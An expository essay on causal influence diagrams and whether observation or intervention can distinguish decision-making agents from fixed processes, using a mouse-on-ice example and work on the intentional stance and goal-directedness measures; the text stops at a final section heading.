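# Telling decision-makers from fixed processes: what observation and intervention can identify in influence diagrams

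## Influence diagrams, decision rules and the two levels of intervention

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node is labelled as something a decision-maker chooses, something that chance or physical law settles, or a measure of how well the decision-maker fares. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and credit the diagrams with replacing awkward decision trees with a single picture of the order of decisions and the information behind them. People who draw influence diagrams usually take the labels for granted because they know, or assume, who is deciding and what for. For a system that nobody understands in advance, the evidence that would justify the labels is much less clear.

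*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit. The rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it is optimal for reducing the flow of water. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change its price, but widening the pipe would not change the rock. The rock is an extreme case of a fixed process, a system whose rule from inputs to outputs stays the same when the consequences of its outputs change.

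A program that posts prices for a shop might recalculate the most profitable price every night, or it might read prices from a table that somebody compiled years ago. While the market stays the same, the two kinds of program can post identical prices. Researchers disagree about how to tell such systems apart. Some rely on records of behaviour and others on experiments. In an experiment, it matters a good deal whether the system gets a chance to respond.

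### Decision problems as graphs

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams from one decision-maker, or agent, to several. Later work mostly cites the journal article of the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has three types of node. A chance node (an oval) is a variable that a fixed mechanism sets. The model gives its probability distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node (a rectangle) is a variable that an agent sets, and the model gives no distribution for it. A utility node (a diamond) is a variable whose expected value an agent tries to maximise. An agent with several utility nodes tries to maximise the expected value of their sum.

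Arrows into chance and utility nodes mean dependence. An arrow into a decision node is an information edge, meaning that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable it comes from when choosing. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice is considering building a patio and wants an ocean view from it, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view. Alice can poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is getting sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it. He can pay for a tree doctor. Alice later decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is. One information edge runs from the tree's sickness to Bob's decision, and another runs from the doctor's visit to Alice's patio decision. No arrow runs from the poisoning to Bob's decision, because he does not know whether it happened.

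A decision rule maps what an agent observes at a decision to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each available action. Alice has two decisions and therefore two decision rules, which together make up her policy. A decision rule has the same mathematical form as the distribution at a chance node. Once every decision node has a rule, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a graph of ordinary random variables with a joint probability distribution. That distribution determines each agent's expected utility.

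The model must specify how agents choose their decision rules. The usual assumption is that each agent plays a best response, which is a rule that maximises its expected utility given the environment and the other agents' rules. If every agent does this, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating alone.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hiring game. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

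The game has several equilibria. In one, lazy workers never go to university, hard workers go half the time, and the system hires every graduate and four-fifths of the rest. A hard worker then expects 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without, so has no reason to change. A lazy worker expects 3 with a degree and 4 without. A third of the non-graduates are hard workers, and at that proportion the firm loses a third of a point on average whether it hires a non-graduate or rejects one.

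These calculations make the restrictive assumption that all agents know the game they are in, including its probabilities and payoffs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that MAIDs cannot in general represent agents who hold different beliefs about the game. The assumption also matters for experiments, because an agent can respond to a change in its environment only if it finds out about the change.

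### Structural causal models, the do-operator and identifiability

In a structural causal model, every variable V has a set of parents, a noise term for whatever the model leaves out, and a function f that computes V from the two: V = f(parents of V, noise of V). The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. Each case is generated by drawing the noise and applying the functions in order, parents before children. Over many cases, this yields a joint distribution of all the variables. A MAID becomes a structural causal model once its agents have chosen their rules, provided that its arrows are causal. In Koller and Milch's definition, the arrows may express only statistical dependence. Hammond and colleagues require the arrows to be causal whatever rules the agents choose, and call the result a causal game.

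The do-operator, written do(Y = y), represents an experiment that sets Y from outside. It replaces the function for Y with the constant y and leaves the other functions unchanged. On the graph, this means cutting every arrow into Y. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that replacing the function and cutting the arrows agree for models without cycles, as long as the graph contains no idle arrows, meaning arrows from a parent that has no effect on the function's output. An idle arrow into a variable that the experimenter sets is harmless, because the cut removes it. A soft intervention replaces the function for Y with another function, which need not be constant.

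In the hiring game, setting a variable and observing it give different expected utilities. In the equilibrium above, a worker seen at university must be hard-working, so the worker's expected utility is 4. Suppose instead that someone forces the worker to go without informing the hiring system. Temperament is upstream of the choice, so the odds that the worker is hard-working stay even. The average cost of university is then 1.5, which lowers expected utility to 3.5.

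A feature of a model is identifiable if a stated kind of data, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. If two variables A and B are correlated, a model with an arrow from A to B and a model with the arrow reversed can reproduce the same joint distribution. The models are then observationally equivalent, meaning that no observational record of A and B, however long, can distinguish them. An experiment can distinguish them, because if the experimenter sets A and the distribution of B shifts, the arrow runs from A to B. The same difficulty arises in larger graphs, and *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) gives it as the reason why learning causal structure often calls for interventions.

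Even experiments on variables cannot always identify the function that produces a decision. Hammond and colleagues observe that infinitely many deterministic functions will usually produce the same distribution over a decision. For example, a person sees a red or green light, tosses a coin and goes left or right. They might go left on heads whatever the light, or go left on heads under red and on tails under green. Either way they go left half the time under each light, so an experimenter cannot distinguish the two functions by controlling the light. The functions differ only in what the person would have done on the same toss had the light been the other colour.

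### Mechanism variables

Ordinary causal models assume that an intervention stays local. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example that turning on a garden hose wets the ground and doesn't change how rain wets it. But when customers become more price-sensitive, the link between price and sales changes, and the firm changes its pricing rule in response. An influence diagram cannot show this because it includes the variables but not how they depend on one another.

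Hammond and colleagues therefore add a second layer. They call the original diagram's variables object-level variables and give each one a new parent, a mechanism variable, which represents how it depends on its other parents. A decision node's mechanism variable is its decision rule, while a chance node's might be the probability that a worker is lazy. Arrows between mechanism variables show which mechanisms respond to which. The complete two-layer graph is called a mechanised causal graph. Arrows between mechanism variables may form loops, unlike those between object-level variables, and often do when two agents each need to know the other's rule.

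The tree example has an arrow in only one direction between the rule for poisoning and the rule for calling the doctor. Alice's best rule depends on Bob's, because whether poisoning the tree benefits her depends on how likely he is to call a doctor when it looks sick. Bob's best rule does not depend on Alice's, because he sees whether the tree is sick and, in Koller and Milch's model, poison affects the tree's survival only by making it sick. The chance that Alice poisoned it therefore makes no difference to what he should do.

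Dawid had already drawn mechanisms as nodes in 2002, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that his mechanism nodes had no parents, so none of them could respond to another. The newer models add arrows between mechanisms, and these arrows distinguish decision-makers from fixed processes such as hoses and rain. Kenton and colleagues start with a version of the graph that has no "decision" or "utility" labels and try to recover the labels from these arrows.

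### Two levels of intervention

The two layers of variables allow two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention sets a variable's value after the agents have settled on their decision rules, so no agent can revise its rule in response. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its parents. It happens before the agents settle on their rules, so they can take the change into account. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind post-policy and the second pre-policy.

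The same change can have different effects at the two levels. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If this is a mechanism intervention, the firm knows about the lottery before its hiring system computes a rule. A degree now gives no information about temperament. With either temperament equally likely, the firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring a worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so the system hires everybody. Hammond and colleagues put the worker's expected utility at 4.25, which is 5 for a certain job minus half of the average university cost of 1.5.

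When the lottery is run as an object-level intervention on the equilibrium described earlier, the system still hires all graduates and four-fifths of non-graduates, because it has no information about the intervention. Workers whom the lottery sends to university expect 3.5 and the others expect 4, for an average of 3.75. The half-point shortfall comes entirely from the unchanged hiring rule.

Pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, though the names suggest a difference in timing. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) describes a pre-policy intervention as visible to every agent and a post-policy intervention as visible to none, and extends the theory to interventions that only some of the agents can see. An example of this last kind would be a tax change that large firms hear about but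 small firms miss.

Kenton and colleagues use repeated play to give a more practical meaning to intervening "before" an animal or a program has a decision rule. Suppose an agent faces the same situation repeatedly and adjusts its rule using only past episodes. If an experimenter changes something in a single episode after learning has converged, the agent cannot have learned from the change by the time it acts in that episode, so the change is an object-level intervention. If the experimenter makes the change in every episode, the agent can learn from earlier episodes and adapt, so it is a mechanism intervention. The experimenter can measure a decision rule by observing many episodes after learning has converged, although strictly this would take infinitely many.

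They also show how a mechanised graph arises from repeated play, using a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. With two rounds, the program's rule in round two depends on its pick and reward in round one. That reward depended on the reward mechanism, which sets how well each option is rewarded. A path therefore leads from the round-one reward mechanism, through the round-one reward, to the round-two rule. If the graph omits the round-one pick and reward, this path becomes a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the rule. The two rounds can then be merged, with the convention that observing the merged rule means looking at round two, while intervening on a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds. The merged graph has a single arrow from the mechanism for rewards to the mechanism for choices. This arrow reflects how the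 consequences of earlier choices shaped the later rule, although it seems to point backwards in time, from a consequence to the choice that produces it.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues give a small example with all of these parts. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. X is the square it reaches. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

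The influence diagram is a chain, D → X → U, where D is a decision node, X a chance node and U a utility node. No arrow enters D because the mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so its decision rule is a single number, the probability of going right. The mechanised causal graph adds three mechanism variables: D̃ for the decision rule, X̃ for the slipperiness of the ice (the value of p) and Ũ for the placement of the cheese (the value of q). Picking the mouse up and putting it down on the left in one episode is an object-level intervention on X. Treating the ice so that p takes a new value in every episode, with time for the mouse to learn, is a mechanism intervention on X̃.

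If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.70. This is the sum of the probability that it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the probability that it slips and the cheese is on the left, 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. If it chooses left, it finds the cheese with probability 0.30, the sum of 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for keeping its footing and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for slipping to the right. Given these probabilities for the ice and the cheese, the mouse's best response is to always choose right.

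## Why one record of behaviour fits both a decision-maker and a fixed process

The mouse on the ice learned to go right because the cheese is usually there. Suppose we put a clockwork mouse that always heads right on the same ice, with the same odds of where the cheese will be. If an observer films a thousand episodes of the clockwork mouse and a thousand of the living mouse after it has finished learning, the two films will match apart from chance differences in the ice and the cheese. A short argument shows that the same is true in much larger influence diagrams.

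### Swapping a decision node for a chance node

Once the agents have chosen their decision rules, an influence diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, so a modeller can redraw each decision node as a chance node. In the conversion described in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), the chance node keeps the decision node's possible values and parents, and the decision rule becomes its conditional distribution.

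Hammond and colleagues write the probability of any complete outcome as a product with one factor per node:

P(outcome) = ∏ P(v | parents of V) × ∏ π_D(d | parents of D)

The first product is over the chance and utility nodes, and the second is over the decision nodes, where π_D is the decision rule at D. A fixed process that uses the same table of probabilities contributes the same factor, so the probability of every outcome is unchanged. This holds whether the table came from a calculation, years of learning or a designer's arbitrary choice.

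For the mice, the formula is P(D, X, U) = π(D) × P(X | D) × P(U | X), and π(right) = 1 for both mice. The ice and the cheese determine the other two factors, which are also the same for both. The argument also covers random rules, because if a living mouse went right in 60% of episodes, the toymaker could match it by fitting the toy with a weighted spinner.

Film of the living mouse while it was still learning would look different, because the mouse would be trying both directions. But the toymaker could build a toy mouse that does the same for fifty episodes and then always goes right.

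### Experiments that leave the rule alone

The table gives the results of several object-level interventions, each made after learning has finished and lasting a single episode. The probabilities are the same for both mice, so these interventions don't tell the two apart, even though experiments can settle questions about cause and effect that observation cannot.

| What the experimenter does | Mouse heads right | Mouse ends on the right | Mouse gets the cheese |
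|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Makes the mouse head left (D = left) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Puts the mouse down on the left (X = left) | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hands over cheese regardless (U = 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Polishes the ice so that p falls to 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The living mouse does badly on the polished ice. If it headed left, it would usually slip to the right and would find the cheese with probability 0.74. But it had no warning and cannot revise its rule within the episode, so it heads right as usual, like the clockwork mouse.

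The do-operator removes the factor for the variable the experimenter sets and leaves the others unchanged. Setting D removes π, the only factor whose origin was in doubt. Setting any other variable leaves π in place, and π is the same for both mice. The same holds in any causal game, where Hammond and colleagues calculate the effect of an object-level intervention in the ordinary way on a causal network.

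A fixed process can also match an agent on questions about what would have happened in a particular episode had something been different. To do so, it has to copy the function and the source of randomness that produce the agent's choices, as well as the probabilities of those choices.

More elaborate experiments on the variables do no better. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) considers a procedure in which the experimenter notes the value each variable would naturally take, then forces it to take a chosen value. For example, the experimenter might note that a mouse was about to head right, then make it head left. According to the paper, this procedure reveals everything that anyone can learn about the causal structure and its parameters by interacting with the recorded variables. The two mice have the same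 structure and parameters, so the procedure cannot tell them apart. A randomised experiment can establish that D → X → U and measure both p and q, but it cannot show whether D is a decision node.

### Every rule is a best response to something

Conversely, a modeller can present the clockwork mouse as a decision-maker. The simplest way is to give it a constant utility. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that every policy is optimal for an agent with a constant reward, so no single experiment can rule such a reward out. This works for any rule, including a random one, though any process would then count as an agent.

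A constant utility gives the mouse no reason to prefer right to left, but a utility that rewards following the rule does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines such a reward for any deterministic policy, giving 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. Following the policy is then the only way to get the highest reward at every step.

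Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish a system's reward from its planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. They list three combinations of planner and reward that produce the same policy. Applied to the mice, the first is a clockwork mouse whose planner ignores rewards, the second is a mouse that likes heading right and does what it likes, and the third is a mouse that dislikes heading right and reliably does whatever it dislikes most. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more film would not help tell the three apart.

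McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result for systems that receive inputs and produce actions over time. An observer interprets such a system as an agent by attributing to it a belief about its environment and a goal, an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of success at least once in the environment it supposedly believes in. They show that a policy is the unique optimum under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can attribute belief in an environment where a single departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible.

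Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials, which is much more than a record of what it actually did. They describe the theorem as "in a sense" a no-go theorem, because it challenges the idea that agents' behaviour has some special feature that an observer could test for.

Unlike a deterministic rule, a random rule cannot ordinarily be the unique best response. Suppose a mouse goes right 60% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.6 times the value of going right plus 0.4 times the value of going left. If one direction has a higher value, the mouse would do better by always choosing it. If both have the same value, always going right is as good as the mixture.

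McGregor and colleagues mention an exception for agents with limited memory, known as the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but cannot remember whether they have already passed the first. A driver who always turns off leaves too early, and one who never turns off misses both exits. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, which is the best any rule can do.

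A fixed process can replace any decision-maker without any change to the other variables, but a decision-maker can replace any fixed process only if the modeller is free to choose the utility, and sometimes the beliefs as well. Suppose everyone agrees that the utility is cheese and that the mouse knows the odds. A clockwork mouse that always goes left finds cheese with probability 0.30 when it could have found it with probability 0.70, so it is not maximising its expected cheese. Behaviour can therefore refute a specific claim about what a system maximises, but not the claim that the system follows a fixed rule.

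McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is often useful to explain a system's behaviour by saying it believes anything else would fail. But their framework cannot rank the interpretations it permits, so it cannot exclude this one.

### Several variables can serve as the utility

The ambiguity remains even if we know that D is a decision node. A mouse should go right if it wants cheese, if it likes the right-hand square (which it then reaches with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25), or if it enjoys heading right and doesn't care where it ends up. All three mice would produce the film described above and the table of experimental results. The diamond that marks U as the utility node doesn't affect the probabilities, so a modeller could move it to X without contradicting the data.

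How a variable is labelled also depends on which other variables the model includes. If a model leaves out the true utility variable but includes its parents, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label the parents as utilities. A researcher who never recorded the cheese would conclude that the mouse valued its own position. Similarly, if the model leaves out a decision, the procedure will label the variables directly downstream of it as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept this and treat the labels as meaningful only relative to a chosen set of variables.

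Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has faced the problem of ambiguous utility from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future. Their result applies to agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random, so it assumes that the system is an agent of a known kind, which is in doubt for the clockwork mouse.

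### Arrows and labels

The ambiguity about labels is easy to confuse with a more familiar one about the direction of arrows. Suppose the observer films a mouse that sometimes goes left, so that D varies. Once the observer knows which square the mouse reached, the mouse's original choice gives no further information about whether it got the cheese. The chain D → X → U, the reversed chain D ← X ← U and the fork D ← X → U all imply this independence, so the film is consistent with all three.

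Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) gives the test for this. The graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and must agree on every place where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. With enough observational data, a researcher can identify the class of equivalent graphs that contains the true one, assuming faithfulness, which means that independences in the data reflect missing arrows rather than effects that happen to cancel out.

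Intervening on a variable also shows the direction of the arrows that touch it. In the mouse's chain, both arrows touch X. If the experimenter puts the mouse down in a random square, the mouse's chance of finding cheese depends on the square, but its earlier choice does not. Only D → X → U fits both facts. In larger graphs, one intervention may not be enough to identify the true graph. Hauser and Bühlmann give an example of three equivalent graphs in which an intervention on one variable rules out one alternative to the true graph but not the other.

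Ansanelli and colleagues find that when there are hidden variables, certain causal structures remain indistinguishable however thoroughly an experimenter probes the recorded variables. For example, an experimenter cannot distinguish a direct arrow between two variables from a path that runs through an unrecorded step. They also find that quite weak interventions are enough to recover everything about the structure that can be recovered. The experimenter only needs to force each variable to one particular value, and to do this for every combination of variables. They give the example of a researcher who can ask people to stop smoking but cannot ethically ask them to start.

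None of this work on arrows helps to assign the labels. The experimenter can know every arrow and every probability for the two mice and still not know which mouse is which. Kenton and colleagues give an example of a system with no agents, in which one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Its graph is a chain of the same shape as the mouse's.

Decisions can also make arrows harder to find. Both mice always head right, so D never varies and cannot correlate with anything. In the film, they end up on the right in 75% of episodes. A floor that sent mice to the right 75% of the time, whatever they chose, would produce the same film. Neither mouse ever chooses left, so the probability of reaching the right-hand square after choosing left is undefined in the record. Faithfulness fails, and a method that relies on correlations will miss the arrow from D to X.

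Constant decisions are not rare. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion to the paper by McGregor and colleagues, notes that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy. If a mouse observes nothing before choosing, a deterministic policy means making the same choice every time. The better the living mouse has learned such a policy, the less evidence the film contains that its choices affect anything.

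An object-level intervention, such as making the mouse head left in some episodes, helps by revealing the arrow from D to X. Information edges into D are harder to recover, because an agent may see something and have no use for it.

### Learning influence diagrams with the labels declared

Early work on learning influence diagrams from data assumed that the labels were already known. Heckerman (1995), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, reasoned that decision-makers know what information they have when they choose and what their utility depends on. The method therefore takes the information edges and the parents of the utility node as given, and learns only the arrows into chance nodes and those nodes' probabilities.

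Heckerman treats the decisions as chance variables and applies standard methods for learning Bayesian networks. No learned arrow may enter a decision node, and the learned arrows may not form a cycle with the declared information edges.

This is a sensible approach for an analyst advising a client, who can say which variables are decisions. Treating these decisions as chance variables is the same swap that makes the two mice indistinguishable. It is harmless here because the analyst can restore the labels afterwards, which would be impossible with an unfamiliar system that had no labels to begin with.

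The standard methods also assume parameter independence, which means that learning the probabilities at one node gives no information about the probabilities at another. This assumption holds for the clockwork mouse, whose direction has nothing to do with the ice, but not for the living mouse, which would have learned to go left if p had been below 0.5. Heckerman recognised that the mechanisms in a system can depend on one another, as when overheating makes two components of a circuit fail together, and proposed adding variables, such as the temperature, until the dependence disappeared. Kenton and colleagues instead treat a rule that depends on how the rest of the system works as the mark of an agent.

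## The view that observed behaviour is enough to tell agents from devices

On a view that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one. If this works equally well for the living mouse and the clockwork mouse, they are equally agents, and the film leaves out no further fact about which one is an agent.

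### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the predictor relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the predictor assumes the thing will do what its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly.

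The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. He holds that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer, not just that the stance is convenient. Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes an earlier statement by Dennett that the matter is "settled pragmatically", without asking whether the object really has beliefs.

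Agency is still an objective matter on this view. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. If they never saw humans as having beliefs and desires, they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. But predictions can be more or less successful, so it is natural to treat agency as a matter of degree too.

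In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett requires more than predictive success to justify describing something in terms of goals. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a physiological description is unlikely to reveal anything that all of these have in common. Saying that the animal is after food does identify something they share. A single mechanism already unifies a thermostat's behaviour, so there is less reason to describe the thermostat in terms of goals.

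### Weighing agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description specifies a goal, and the observer works out what a system with that goal would do.

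On the device side, the observer lists candidate rules and gives them weights that add up to 1. M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that these rules assign to the recorded outputs.

To model the system as an agent, the observer lists candidate utility functions and finds the best actions under each, given how the environment works. Real agents make mistakes, so the modelled agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over the utility functions, to get M_g.

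The two sides start with a probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues call this a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's lists and weights.

The experimenters tried the method on a triangle whose moves they chose. It could move up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four candidate goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which was a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 contexts. A table assigning one of four moves to each context can be filled in 4²⁴ ways, or more than 10¹⁴, and the calculation also allowed for noise in each context.

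The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better fit. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
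| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The verdicts mostly match what a person would say. The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even the clumsy route to the blue balloon is classed as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

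The result for the random path is less reassuring, because guessing each of the 100 moves with probability one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method has no third category, so it classifies the path as a device only because that description scores less badly than the agent one.

On the switching path, the result depends on how agents are modelled. The score is 30.30 when agents may change goals along the way. When they must keep one goal throughout, it is 92.14, and "device" would have won on the same moves. The wall-following path raises a similar doubt about the list of goals. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid them.

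### The mouse as a test case

The same formulas apply to the mouse on the ice. It observes nothing before choosing, so a device has only one context, and the only unknown is how often it goes right. If every frequency is equally likely beforehand, a device produces a film of T episodes, all to the right, with probability 1/(T + 1). An agent that wants cheese goes right with probability 1 − ε each time, and averaging (1 − ε)ᵀ over all values of ε also gives 1/(T + 1). The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at exactly one half however long the film is, and the same is true for films that mix lefts and rights.

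The result changes if the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on. Suppose the cheese is on the left in ten episodes and on the right in ten, and the mouse always heads towards it. The device side needs a separate habit for each smell and gives the film a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent side has one error rate for both situations and gives 1/21. The probability of "agent" rises to 121/142, or 0.85. With four different cues and ten episodes of each, it would be 0.997. This is close to Bennett's point about food-seeking, since a single goal covers behaviour that the device side can only describe with a separate habit for each cue.

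But a toymaker could fit a clockwork mouse with four sensors and wire each one to turn the mouse towards the cheese. A film of this mouse would also give a probability of 0.997.

Orseau and colleagues would accept that result. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. They conclude that an entirely reactive system may strongly invite the intentional stance.

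### The prior over devices

The 24-context table was convenient for a small grid. For a general method, Orseau and colleagues consider including every rule a computer could follow and giving each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so that rules with shorter programs count for more.

One of these programs, however, is a planner, which takes a goal and computes the best action. Together, the planner and a goal form a device that does whatever an agent with that goal would do. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and this description is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the planner. This puts an upper limit on the odds in favour of "agent", however long the record.

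Another option is a prior that also penalises rules for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so this prior gives less weight to devices that plan, and the ceiling rises. But agents still incur no penalty for planning time, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest handicapping the agents, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. They give no rule for how big the handicap should be, and it is hard to see how a record of behaviour could determine its size.

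One of the three, Simon McGregor, has since become more doubtful. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which McGregor co-wrote, objects that the method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and questions whether it could distinguish the two even in principle. McGregor and colleagues also present their no-go theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge to this approach. The weights partly answer this challenge, because a far-fetched goal can have a very low weight without being impossible, but this makes the choice of weights even more important.

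### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies Dennett's idea to influence diagrams. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well one can predict a decision D by assuming that D optimises a utility U.

To make predictions, the method needs a model of an agent that may not be very good at getting what it wants. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, it uses the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. This choice adds as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the policy chooses each action d with probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d]), where β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to choose the best action.

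The score of a policy π is:

MEG(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | parents of D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies, and |D| is the number of actions available at D. The first term measures how well the best-fitting π* predicts the system's actions, and the second measures how well a uniform guess would predict them.

In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, or one bit.

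MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility leaves the score unchanged. The score is never negative, and it is zero if the policy chooses uniformly at random or the decisions cannot affect the utility. Its maximum is the sum of log |D| over the decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A uniquely worst policy scores this high because consistently missing a target is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently hitting it.

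If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest among a set of candidates, such as all functions of some chosen variable. The candidates have to exclude functions of the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score for doing what it does. Even then, the score may not identify the goal. If a variable S blocks every path from the decision to T, the score for S is at least as high as the score for T. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through the square it reaches, so a mouse that wants cheese will always score at least as high for the square as for the cheese.

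The measure was tested on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind pushes the agent up one square 30% of the time. The scores fell as the policies became more random. When one move in ten deviated from the best move, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward the search found. When half the moves deviated, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9.

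In another experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal got wider. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score fell overall because more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. The scores with an unknown reward stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went for the nearest goal squares and a narrower reward explained this just as well. With one goal square, the search over possible rewards scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. The search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

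### Both mice score one bit

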